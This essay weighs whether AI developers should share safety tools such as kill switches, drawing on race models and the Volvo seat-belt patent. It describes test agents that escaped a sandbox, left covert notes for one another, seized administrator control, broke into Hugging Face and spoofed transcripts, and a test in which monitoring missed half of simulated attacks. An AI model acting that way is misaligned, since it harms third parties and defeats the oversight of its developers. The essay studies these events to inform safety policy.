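# Should AI developers share safety tools such as kill switches with competitors?

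## What an AI kill switch is and what sharing one would mean

An AI kill switch is any way for people to quickly stop an AI system from running or acting. Examples range from a technician cutting the power in a data centre to a program that cancels a password. Interest in such switches grew in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI systems under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Both are frontier developers, meaning companies that train some of the most capable AI models, and they compete with each other and with firms such as Google and xAI. A developer that builds a better way to stop its systems can keep it, sell it, give it to chosen rivals or publish it, and a government can try to compel one of these choices. The same options exist for other safety tools, meaning software, hardware, tests and written methods whose main use is to prevent, detect or stop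 harm by an AI system.

### From model to agent

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer loads copies onto specialised chips in data centres. A user's request travels over the internet to one of the copies, and the chips compute a reply and send it back. Engineers call this serving the model. A popular model runs as many copies at once, often in several countries, and if one machine fails, its traffic goes to another.

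On its own, a model served this way only returns text. It becomes an agent when a second program, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, carries out any command in the reply, such as opening a web page or running code, and sends back the result with a request for the next step. This loop can run for hours. The harness also keeps the record of what has happened so far, since the model has no memory between requests.

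Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained the arrangement to USA Today in 2026 by comparing the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. Just as an understudy can replace an actor, another model can take over if the connection to OpenAI fails, because the harness can send the same task to Anthropic, Google or a Chinese model. Nguyen said a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code, which can sit on almost any computer on the internet. The company that serves the model may therefore not control the harness or know where it is.

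### Kinds of kill switch

The crudest switch cuts the power or the network. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that in a single building this could be "trivially easy". Cutting the power stops everything there, including customers' work unrelated to the misbehaving agent. Copies of the model in other data centres keep running, and The Indian Express (2026) notes that data centres have backup systems designed to save workloads in an outage. A sudden shutdown could also disturb power grids or financial systems that rely on the model. Cutting only the network is milder because the chips keep computing, though nothing inside the building can act on the outside world.

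A developer can instead stop serving the model by removing it from all servers and locking away the weights. Every agent that depends on that model then stalls, wherever its harness runs. The harness keeps running, however, and can switch to a competitor's model. The switch also does not affect copies the developer does not hold, such as stolen weights or weights it has published for anyone to download.

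A narrower kind of kill switch revokes an agent's access. Agents act through credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts and databases. Once an operator cancels these, the agent can still generate commands, but they fail. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells such a product. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft, as the seller, claims that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The model keeps running for everyone else, and an agent can keep acting through any credentials the operator does not know about.

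Another kind of kill switch is a watchdog, a monitor that can stop what it monitors. It runs on separate hardware because an agent that takes over a computer also takes over any off switch installed on it. The watchdog might track network traffic or power use from outside and cut the connection when something looks wrong, or when human operators stop renewing their permission. It can stop only what lies behind that connection. A related 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would put the control into the chip. The chip would need a valid "operating license" to work, and when that expired, any model running on the chip would stop, whoever owned the model. Chips without the mechanism would be unaffected, so the think tank wanted every country with access to the technology to coordinate.

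All of these depend on a person or an automated system noticing trouble in time. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of them every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the result doesn't estimate how often monitoring would fail in ordinary use, but it does mean that even a perfect switch could go unused while an agent did damage. A switch is also a target, because hackers who took control of one could turn off a system that hospitals or banks were using.

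### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers, in July 2026. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from the internet, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

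The trouble had started in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service, and some agents reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the public internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

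Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI compared credentials with Hugging Face only on 20 July, after a new alarm on its own side, and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. It told the public on 21 July.

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then examined the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt, counted about 1,200 agents that ran in separate sandboxes but used a common message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).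 METR's totals were more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. METR also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, which is another argument for a watchdog that does not rely on the agents' own records. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The figures therefore leave out May and June, when OpenAI had its early warnings.

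OpenAI used most of the switches described above once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it blocked the test and cut network access. By 23 July it had locked the weights and, according to its staff, shut down the whole family of research models. On 29 July staff found one more version, which had little traffic, and shut that down too. Stopping the models for good took nine days, even within one company that knew its systems and wanted to stop them.

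OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run on 27 June but judged that the alarm did not call for it, so the problem does not seem to have been a missing off switch. Much of the company's repair plan concerns that judgement. Monitoring software is meant to alert staff to suspicious activity within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task. It estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the break-in.

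### Who else paid for it

Companies that had no part in OpenAI's decisions were the first to be harmed. Hugging Face had to clean out its systems, JFrog had to patch flaws, and agents had used customer accounts at two other services as staging posts. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it.

The incident also affected rival developers. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed the aftermath for its clients in 2026, describes it as a wake-up call for the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited it on 12 September when he called on all frontier developers to slow down, and it gave lawmakers who wanted compulsory kill switches a new example. But METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, not only OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident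 METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and Anthropic had reported escapes of its own.

That makes it hard to say how far the incident prompted the most serious official response, an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but accounts of when the investigation started conflict. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported for Axios that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the hack, which would mean before 21 July. The New York Post reported that it had been under way for months, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). But the Post's source, a senior FTC official quoted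 in French in ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, said that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had launched it a few weeks earlier, which fits August or September better.

The best evidence of a connection is in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A senior official told Reuters that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the hack and that the hack made the matter more urgent. This suggests that the hack hastened a probe that might well have happened anyway, but it does not establish when the probe began, since concerns can precede an investigation.

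The probe has since widened to safety incidents in general. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies also received such demands, and that Anthropic warned investors the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models. By 4 November the FTC had not announced any formal action against either company, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026).

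A clearer case of one developer's conduct affecting all the others also came in October. After Anthropic's agents had misused government systems, a White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs ordered every AI company to report incidents immediately.

### What a developer could share

A developer could use "sharing a kill switch" to mean several things that are more modest than the phrase sounds. It need not mean giving a rival the power to shut down the developer's own systems.

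A developer could give a competitor a working tool, in the form of code or hardware that the competitor runs on its own systems. This saves the competitor the most work, provided the tool fits those systems. OpenAI's planned tool for halting tests has to recognise how OpenAI organises and labels its computing jobs, so a rival would probably have to rewrite much of it.

A design or method is easier to share. OpenAI has published its 30-minute rule, which fits in one sentence. But a developer that adopts the rule still has to find people to answer alarms at night and authorize them to stop an expensive run.

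Test results and warnings are different again, because they become less useful over time. From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face had traces of an OpenAI service in its records of the attack and OpenAI had the agents, but neither company had connected the two. A warning in June that agents were escaping during tests would have caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but it would have given outsiders two weeks to prepare.

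Lastly, sharing could mean that a company can ask a rival to shut something down. The backup models Nguyen describes make this useful, because if an agent loses access to OpenAI's model and its harness switches to Anthropic's, OpenAI can only ask Anthropic to act. For the request to work, the two companies need a contact who answers at any hour, a way to prove that the caller is genuine, and an agreement about who pays if the alarm is false. Without that proof, someone could easily use a forged request to take a competitor offline. The rival might also ignore a genuine request. Vermeer argues that a company that isn't liable for failing to use its switch has little reason to use it, because shutting down a data centre angers customers and invites claims for damages. A competitor's request is unlikely to give it much more reason.

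### Who could receive it

Under open release, a developer publishes a tool and lets anyone use and change it. Several developers have done this with some of their tests and monitors. Open release reaches small companies and university groups that would never be on a list of approved recipients. It also reaches people who want to study a safeguard to defeat it, which is why OpenAI reported the flaw in JFrog's software to JFrog first.

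Restricted sharing limits a tool or a warning to recipients who are vetted or bound by an agreement. Developers can then exchange details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders don't get the tool or warning, and agreements between competitors attract attention from competition authorities.

A standards body writes common technical or safety rules and may check that its members follow them. It could collect results from several developers without passing one company's secrets to another. METR's work at OpenAI gives some idea of the terms such a body might work under, though METR is not a standards body. Its investigators saw internal records, and OpenAI could redact what they published. The investigators stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

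A government can do more with a warning than any of these, since it can order other companies to act on it, and bills before Congress would also let the US government order a shutdown. But a government can also use the warning against the sender. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in response to the findings of the company's own investigation, and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details. A rival would need a frank account of a failure to avoid repeating it, and the FTC has been demanding such accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic.

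## Why a developer gains or loses by helping a rival be safe

A developer that gives a rival a safety tool gives up part of its lead, but it also reduces the risk of an accident at the rival that could bring investigations and new rules for the whole industry. A calculation with invented figures helps show when the exchange is worthwhile.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer owns a kill switch that would cut a rival's chance of a serious accident from 4 per cent a year to 2 per cent. An accident would cost the company that caused it $10 billion and the other developers $5 billion each. Society as a whole, including the developers, would lose $100 billion. Sharing the tool would cost the owner a one-time $150 million, because customers who chose its products for their safety would have less reason to stay.

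The owner's expected saving is the fall in risk multiplied by its own loss, which is 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million a year. Over one year that does not cover the $150 million, so an owner interested only in profit refuses. Society would have gained 2 per cent of $100 billion, or $2 billion. The owner counts only a twentieth of that benefit because the rest of the loss from a rival's accident is an externality, borne by others.

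With four such rivals, the owner would save $400 million, so it would share the tool. This assumes that it loses the same $150 million however many rivals receive the tool, which is plausible if publishing it once ends the owner's advantage. If the owner lost another $150 million for each recipient, it would lose $600 million in total and refuse all four. Over two years, the saving from just one rival would be $200 million, more than the $150 million loss.

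The owner could also sell the tool. A rival that installs it saves 2 per cent of its own $10 billion loss, or $200 million a year, while the owner needs only $50 million to cover its shortfall. Any price between those two amounts leaves both companies better off. But the rival has to trust the tool before seeing how it works, and it may not want to depend on a competitor's software in an emergency. Competition law can also complicate such a deal.

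The analysis so far assumes that developers care only about profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, regard that assumption as a kind of worst case, since the people who run and staff AI companies also care about harm to others. They worked at OpenAI, so they were describing their own colleagues, but the owner in the example would need very little goodwill to share. It would share with the single rival if it gave everyone else's benefit 3 per cent of the weight it gave its own.

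### Getting rivals to use the tool

A free tool still costs money to run. It may slow releases, and every false alarm interrupts work that customers are paying for. If these costs are $300 million a year, the rival in the example leaves the tool off, because its own saving is only $200 million. Society then loses the $2 billion benefit even though the owner gave the tool away. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alarms has running costs of this kind.

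In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between kinds of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they have paid. His distinction helps to separate inventing a tool from using it. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the stretch of sea wall on his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the wall is a weakest-link good, and the island is only as safe as its least careful citizen makes it. He contrasted this with a city where several batteries fire at a single incoming missile. One hit saves the city, so only the best shot counts.

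Inventing a kill switch resembles the missile defence, because one good inventor is enough, while using it is closer to the sea wall. Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little to both kinds of good, but that the shortfall tends to be worse for best-shot goods such as the missile defence. Everyone can hope that somebody else will hit the missile, while a citizen who skimps on his wall floods himself along with his neighbours. This suggests that AI developers may wait for one another to invent safety tools. The smaller shortfall for sea walls is only limited reassurance that developers will use the tools, because a developer, unlike the islanders, may bear only a small part of the damage it causes.

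The weakest-link description also fits AI accidents only roughly, because the risks from different developers add up. Suppose the owner in the example already uses its own tool and has a 2 per cent accident chance, while its four rivals are each at 4 per cent. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 17 per cent. It falls to about 10 per cent if all four rivals adopt the tool, and to about 11 per cent if only three do. One holdout therefore removes only part of the benefit, unless it is far more dangerous than the rest. These figures assume that accidents are independent, which would not hold if the shared tool failed at several developers for the same reason.

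### Safer rivals may go faster

A rival might take more risks because it has the tool, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose the rival's chance of an accident rises in proportion to its pace. With the tool, that chance is 2 per cent at its old pace, 3 per cent at 1.5 times that pace, and 4 per cent at twice the pace, which cancels the tool's benefit. For an owner with four such rivals, the yearly saving falls from $400 million at the old pace to $200 million at 1.5 times. Sharing stops being profitable at a little over 1.6 times the old pace. A faster rival would probably also take more of the owner's customers, which would lower this limit.

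*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that compete to deploy a risky technology and reaches a more pessimistic result. When the competitors are holding back the most dangerous versions, making those versions safer achieves less than expected and can even raise the total risk. For example, a company might sell a limited agent with a 5 per cent accident risk because its most capable agent has a risk of 20 per cent. If a new safety tool cuts the 20 per cent to 12, the company might accept that risk and release the capable agent, which would raise the public's risk from 5 per cent to 12. A kill switch could easily have this effect, since a cautious company might hold back an agent until it has a way to stop it.

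The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has built an interactive version of this problem called the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. The app has users imagine a safety breakthrough that reaches every relevant company and government. The post introducing it, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, concluded that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

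*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for how much of the benefit faster work would consume. In its example, three developers race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule fixed the share of computing power that all three could spend on making their models more capable, and set it to maximise their joint interest, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent.

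Gan then made safety research 25 per cent more productive for all three developers. If they had kept racing at the same pace, the risk would have fallen from 75 to 63 per cent. But they responded by raising the share of computing power they used for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk fell only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. That loss is much smaller than the reversal Stafford and his co-authors consider possible.

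The same model may explain why safety tools do little to slow a race. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe summed over the whole race. It is about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers this sum by at least 0.083, while three developers acting together would accept it for a reduction of at least 0.0025. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for commercial leadership, which a shared safety tool does not change. Another 0.005 comes from the externality, meaning that each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds.

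The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because these numbers depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the contest explained less than half of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of measuring it.

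### Races between developers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions take time. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. The teams differ in enmity, which measures how bad it is to lose to a rival. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

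When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Above that, the team behind would prefer to drop its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5. Tied teams take no precautions. A tool that halved the time precautions take for both teams would let the leader double its safety level, which is an argument for tools that are quick to run.

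Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information about the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous, partly because teams cut their precautions when they learn they are close. That would be a reason not to exchange test results that reveal how capable a model is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can change speed at any moment in response to what they see. Frontier developers watch each other's releases over many years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to their situation.

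In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety, where there is no risk. Let m be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and n the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, two cutoffs decide the outcome:

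- lower cutoff = (1 − g)(m − n)
- upper cutoff = (1 − g)m

When the risk is below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain pacing, so they race. Above the upper cutoff, racing is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by slowing down. Between the cutoffs, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Sharing a safety tool can therefore lead firms to slow down or to race, depending on the tool. If m = 2, n = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so at a risk of 0.6 both racing and pacing are possible. A shared research method that raises g to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and then only pacing is possible. But a shared kill switch that halves the risk to 0.3 does not change the cutoffs, and then only racing is possible. The firms slow down partly because they fear a disaster, and the kill switch reduces that fear. This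 example applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to sharing, which they do not model because they take the speed of safety progress as given.

A developer could try to control the effect of sharing by attaching conditions. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the trailing competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. In some circumstances, both sides would keep to such a pact without outside enforcement. A developer could offer its kill switch to a rival that agreed to limit what its agents may do unsupervised, though the developer would need some way to check that the rival complied.

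Sharing can also reward developers for working safely. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models teams that choose between safe work and faster, unsafe work. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the prize for winning is large enough, the teams' private interest conflicts with the common good when the risk of disaster from unsafe work is between about 33 and 78 per cent. A safe team can reward another safe team by giving up some speed to help it, for example by exchanging knowledge. It can also punish an unsafe team by refusing to share, which slows that team down. Rewards encouraged safe choices in several scenarios without slowing development, while punishment sometimes held back innovation.

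A kill switch is a poor reward, however, because withholding it leaves the most careless developer without the tool, and the others have most reason to fear that developer's accidents. Rewards can also fail to improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cautions that subsidies for careful developers do not reliably do so when those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

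### An experiment with an invented race

Direct evidence of how people behave in such races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online were paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

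The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could lose everything earned in the race. This risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

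Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices either. The first result is evidence against risk compensation, since people who faced the lower risk did not measurably take more chances. But the evidence is weak, because a 60 per cent risk is still very high and failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

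The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. When a player had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice in the game. After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead no longer lowered those odds.

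These patterns came from exploratory analysis, so they need to be tested again. The players also had no safety tool to offer, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment cannot show whether people would pay to make a rival safer. It does suggest that developers may decide how careful to be partly by watching each other. If so, a rival that visibly uses a shared kill switch might encourage other developers to be more careful.

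### Whether sharing weakens the motive to invent

A developer that expects its rivals to get its safety research for free may do less of it. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published an influential model of this problem in 1988. Two firms sell the same product. Each does research that lowers its own cost per unit by x and the other firm's by a fraction β of that amount. Firm 1's cost per unit is then A − x₁ − βx₂, where A is the cost without research. The research costs γx²/2, so each further reduction is more expensive than the last. The firms then decide how much to produce, q₁ and q₂, and the market price is a − b(q₁ + q₂).

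Solving the production stage first gives firm 1's output:

q₁ = ((a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂) / 3b

The last term contains the threshold, which is β equal to one half. Firm 2's research lowers firm 1's cost through the spillover, but it lowers firm 2's own cost by more, so firm 2 produces more and pushes down the price. Firm 1 gains from its rival's research if β is above one half and loses if β is below it, because the lower price then outweighs the spillover.

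When each firm chooses its research separately, it does this amount:

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If the firms choose research together to maximise their combined profit, but still compete on output, each does this amount:

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

Firms do the same amount of research whether they decide together or separately when β = ½. Firms that decide together do less if spillovers are smaller, because they stop using research to take business from each other. They do more if spillovers are larger, because each firm takes into account the benefit to the other. The table applies the formulas with a − A = 100 and bγ = 2. Usable research is a firm's own research plus what it receives from its rival.

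| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, chosen separately | Usable research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 40.0 |

Separate firms do half as much research when spillover is complete as when there is none. With complete spillover, each firm also receives all of its rival's results, but this only makes up for the loss, so it ends up with the same 28.6 units. If safety research worked like this, open release would be a poor way to encourage it, and joint research would be much better.

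But there are good reasons to doubt that it does. In the model, a firm gains from a rival's improvement only through what spills back to it, but in the worked example each safer rival saves the developer $100 million a year. Suppose the kill switch does not exist yet and would cost $300 million to develop. Cutting the developer's own accident chance from 4 to 2 per cent would save it $200 million in the first year, which is not enough to justify the work. If the developer can also share the switch with four rivals, it saves another $400 million and loses $150 million of its advantage. The total benefit is then $450 million, so the prospect of sharing makes the switch worth developing.

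Cost-cutting research also saves money for the firm that uses it, whereas a safety tool may raise the user's costs. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin treat the spillover as fixed, while a developer can often choose what to release and when. The temptation that Hirshleifer identified works in the opposite direction, because a developer that expects a rival to release a similar kill switch next year can save its $300 million by waiting. Neither theory establishes which effect is stronger, which depends on how many developers can build the tool and how soon they need it.

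### When cooperation is likely

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety:

- The companies trust each other to cooperate in return.
- They all gain a lot if they cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by taking advantage of the others' cooperation.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

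The hypothetical kill switch does well on the last of these, since each accident costs every other developer $5 billion. It does worse on the third, because the owner loses its $150 million whether or not anyone reciprocates. Developers could reduce that exposure by sharing minor tools first and valuable ones after their rivals had reciprocated. They could also build trust by letting outsiders check who was using what. Askell and her co-authors recommend joint work on shared research problems and more outside oversight for similar reasons.

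They also doubt that being first is always worth much in AI. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in some industries entering later has been the better position. If the same holds for frontier developers, they lose less by sharing than they fear.

Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about safety methods is probably good both for people alive today and for future generations. Openness about source code and scientific results, however, could make the race so close that a team could win only by giving up any safety method that slowed it down. On this view, a developer should publish its kill switch and keep its training methods to itself. But safety and capability can be hard to separate, since a monitor that reliably stops a misbehaving agent also lets a company sell agents for jobs that customers would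 not have trusted them with before.

Gan questions the other half of Bostrom's argument. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model the developers would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This result requires publication to be both complete and immediate. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps any research private has a reason to speed up again.

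## Patents on life-saving devices: Volvo's seat belt and SawStop's saw brake

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In return, the inventor must publish how it works. Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, let its competitors use its patented seat belt for free. SawStop, an American company that makes table saws, kept its patents on a blade brake and asked the US government to require such brakes. Rivals were slow to adopt both devices, though for different reasons.

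### Bohlin's three-point belt

Nils Bohlin designed ejection seats for the aircraft maker Saab before he joined Volvo in 1958. Most car belts at the time crossed either the chest or the hips. A few crossed both, but Bohlin objected in his US patent, *Safety belt*, that these put much of the load on the back of the seat, which could bend forward in a crash, and pressed down on the spine. He anchored his belt to the car instead, at one point behind the shoulder and one on the floor on each side of the seat. A continuous strap runs from the shoulder across the chest to a fastener beside the hip, then back across the hips, and the wearer can fasten it with one hand.

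Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958 and for a US patent a year later. The US patent was granted on 10 July 1962. By then Volvo was already fitting the belt to the front seats of its cars in Scandinavia. The German patent office's (DPMA) *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* dates the first of these cars to 1958, but Bohlin's *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (1981) gives 1959.

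Volvo's handling of the patent is less well documented than the story's fame suggests. The company's own account, Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives*, describes the belt as "effectively gifted" to the industry, "without payment or claims". Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a profile by an American programme that honours inventors, dates the decision to around 1963. Bohlin's 1981 history of the belt does not mention the decision. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traces a popular explanation of Volvo's motive, that the belt was worth more as a free life-saver than as a source of profit, to a 2013 retrospective. Volvo's wording fits a decision not to charge or sue better than it fits a formal surrender of the patent. The difference would matter to a competitor planning to build a product around someone else's invention, because new managers can reverse an informal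 promise.

Volvo claims that the belt has saved at least a million lives worldwide, but its page gives no calculation. *Life-saving invention*, from the Swedish patent office (PRV), attributes a lower figure, hundreds of thousands, to Volvo's own calculations. Better evidence exists for the United States. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used crash records to estimate how many more people would have died in cars without modern safety equipment. Seat belts accounted for 329,715 of the lives saved between 1960 and 2012, according to The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015). That total includes lives saved by simple lap belts, which Bohlin did not invent.

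All these figures measure the effect of the belts, not of the free patent. If Volvo had charged a modest royalty, many carmakers might have paid it, and others might have fitted a somewhat worse belt. The free patent therefore saved fewer lives than the belt did, possibly far fewer.

### From a free patent to a fastened belt

Swedish drivers adopted seat belts early. The national road board estimated in 1962 that more than 60 per cent of cars had some kind of belt in the front. But Bohlin recalled that the three-point belt was almost entirely confined to Volvos until the mid-1960s. Most other cars had a single diagonal strap.

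Some manufacturers then chose a different three-point belt, with the buckle on a length of strap instead of fixed low beside the hip. This belt was easier to install and sell, but it let the hip strap ride up into the abdomen. Bohlin blamed the design for the serious abdominal injuries that several researchers had reported. He was defending his own design, but Swedish regulators agreed with him and in effect excluded the other version in 1966. Volvo had published its patent, but these manufacturers were still not convinced that the buckle's position mattered.

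In the United States, a federal standard required lap and shoulder belts in the front outer seats of new cars from 1 January 1968. It did not specify a design, so many carmakers fitted two separate belts, according to the motoring club AAA Northeast. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the government required a joined three-point belt only in 1973, about ten years after Volvo reportedly opened its patent. US patents then lasted 17 years from the grant date, so Volvo's ran until July 1979. If Volvo had insisted on payment, the 1973 requirement could have forced its competitors to buy licences for six years.

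Most Americans left the new belts unfastened. A survey of drivers in cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years found that 9 to 16 per cent wore only the lap belt and 1 to 6 per cent wore the shoulder belt as well. Buzzers and warning lights raised use to about 28 per cent in some 1973 models, according to a National Academies history. Regulators then required that new cars not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement in 1974. By 1979 only about 11 per cent of drivers wore a belt.

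Comfort made some difference to whether people wore seat belts. When NHTSA observed 84,000 American motorists in 1978, 44.6 per cent of Volvo drivers were wearing their belts, compared with 18.5 per cent of all motorists whose cars had them. Bohlin credited Volvo's more comfortable design, although people who worried about crashes were probably also more likely to buy a Volvo.

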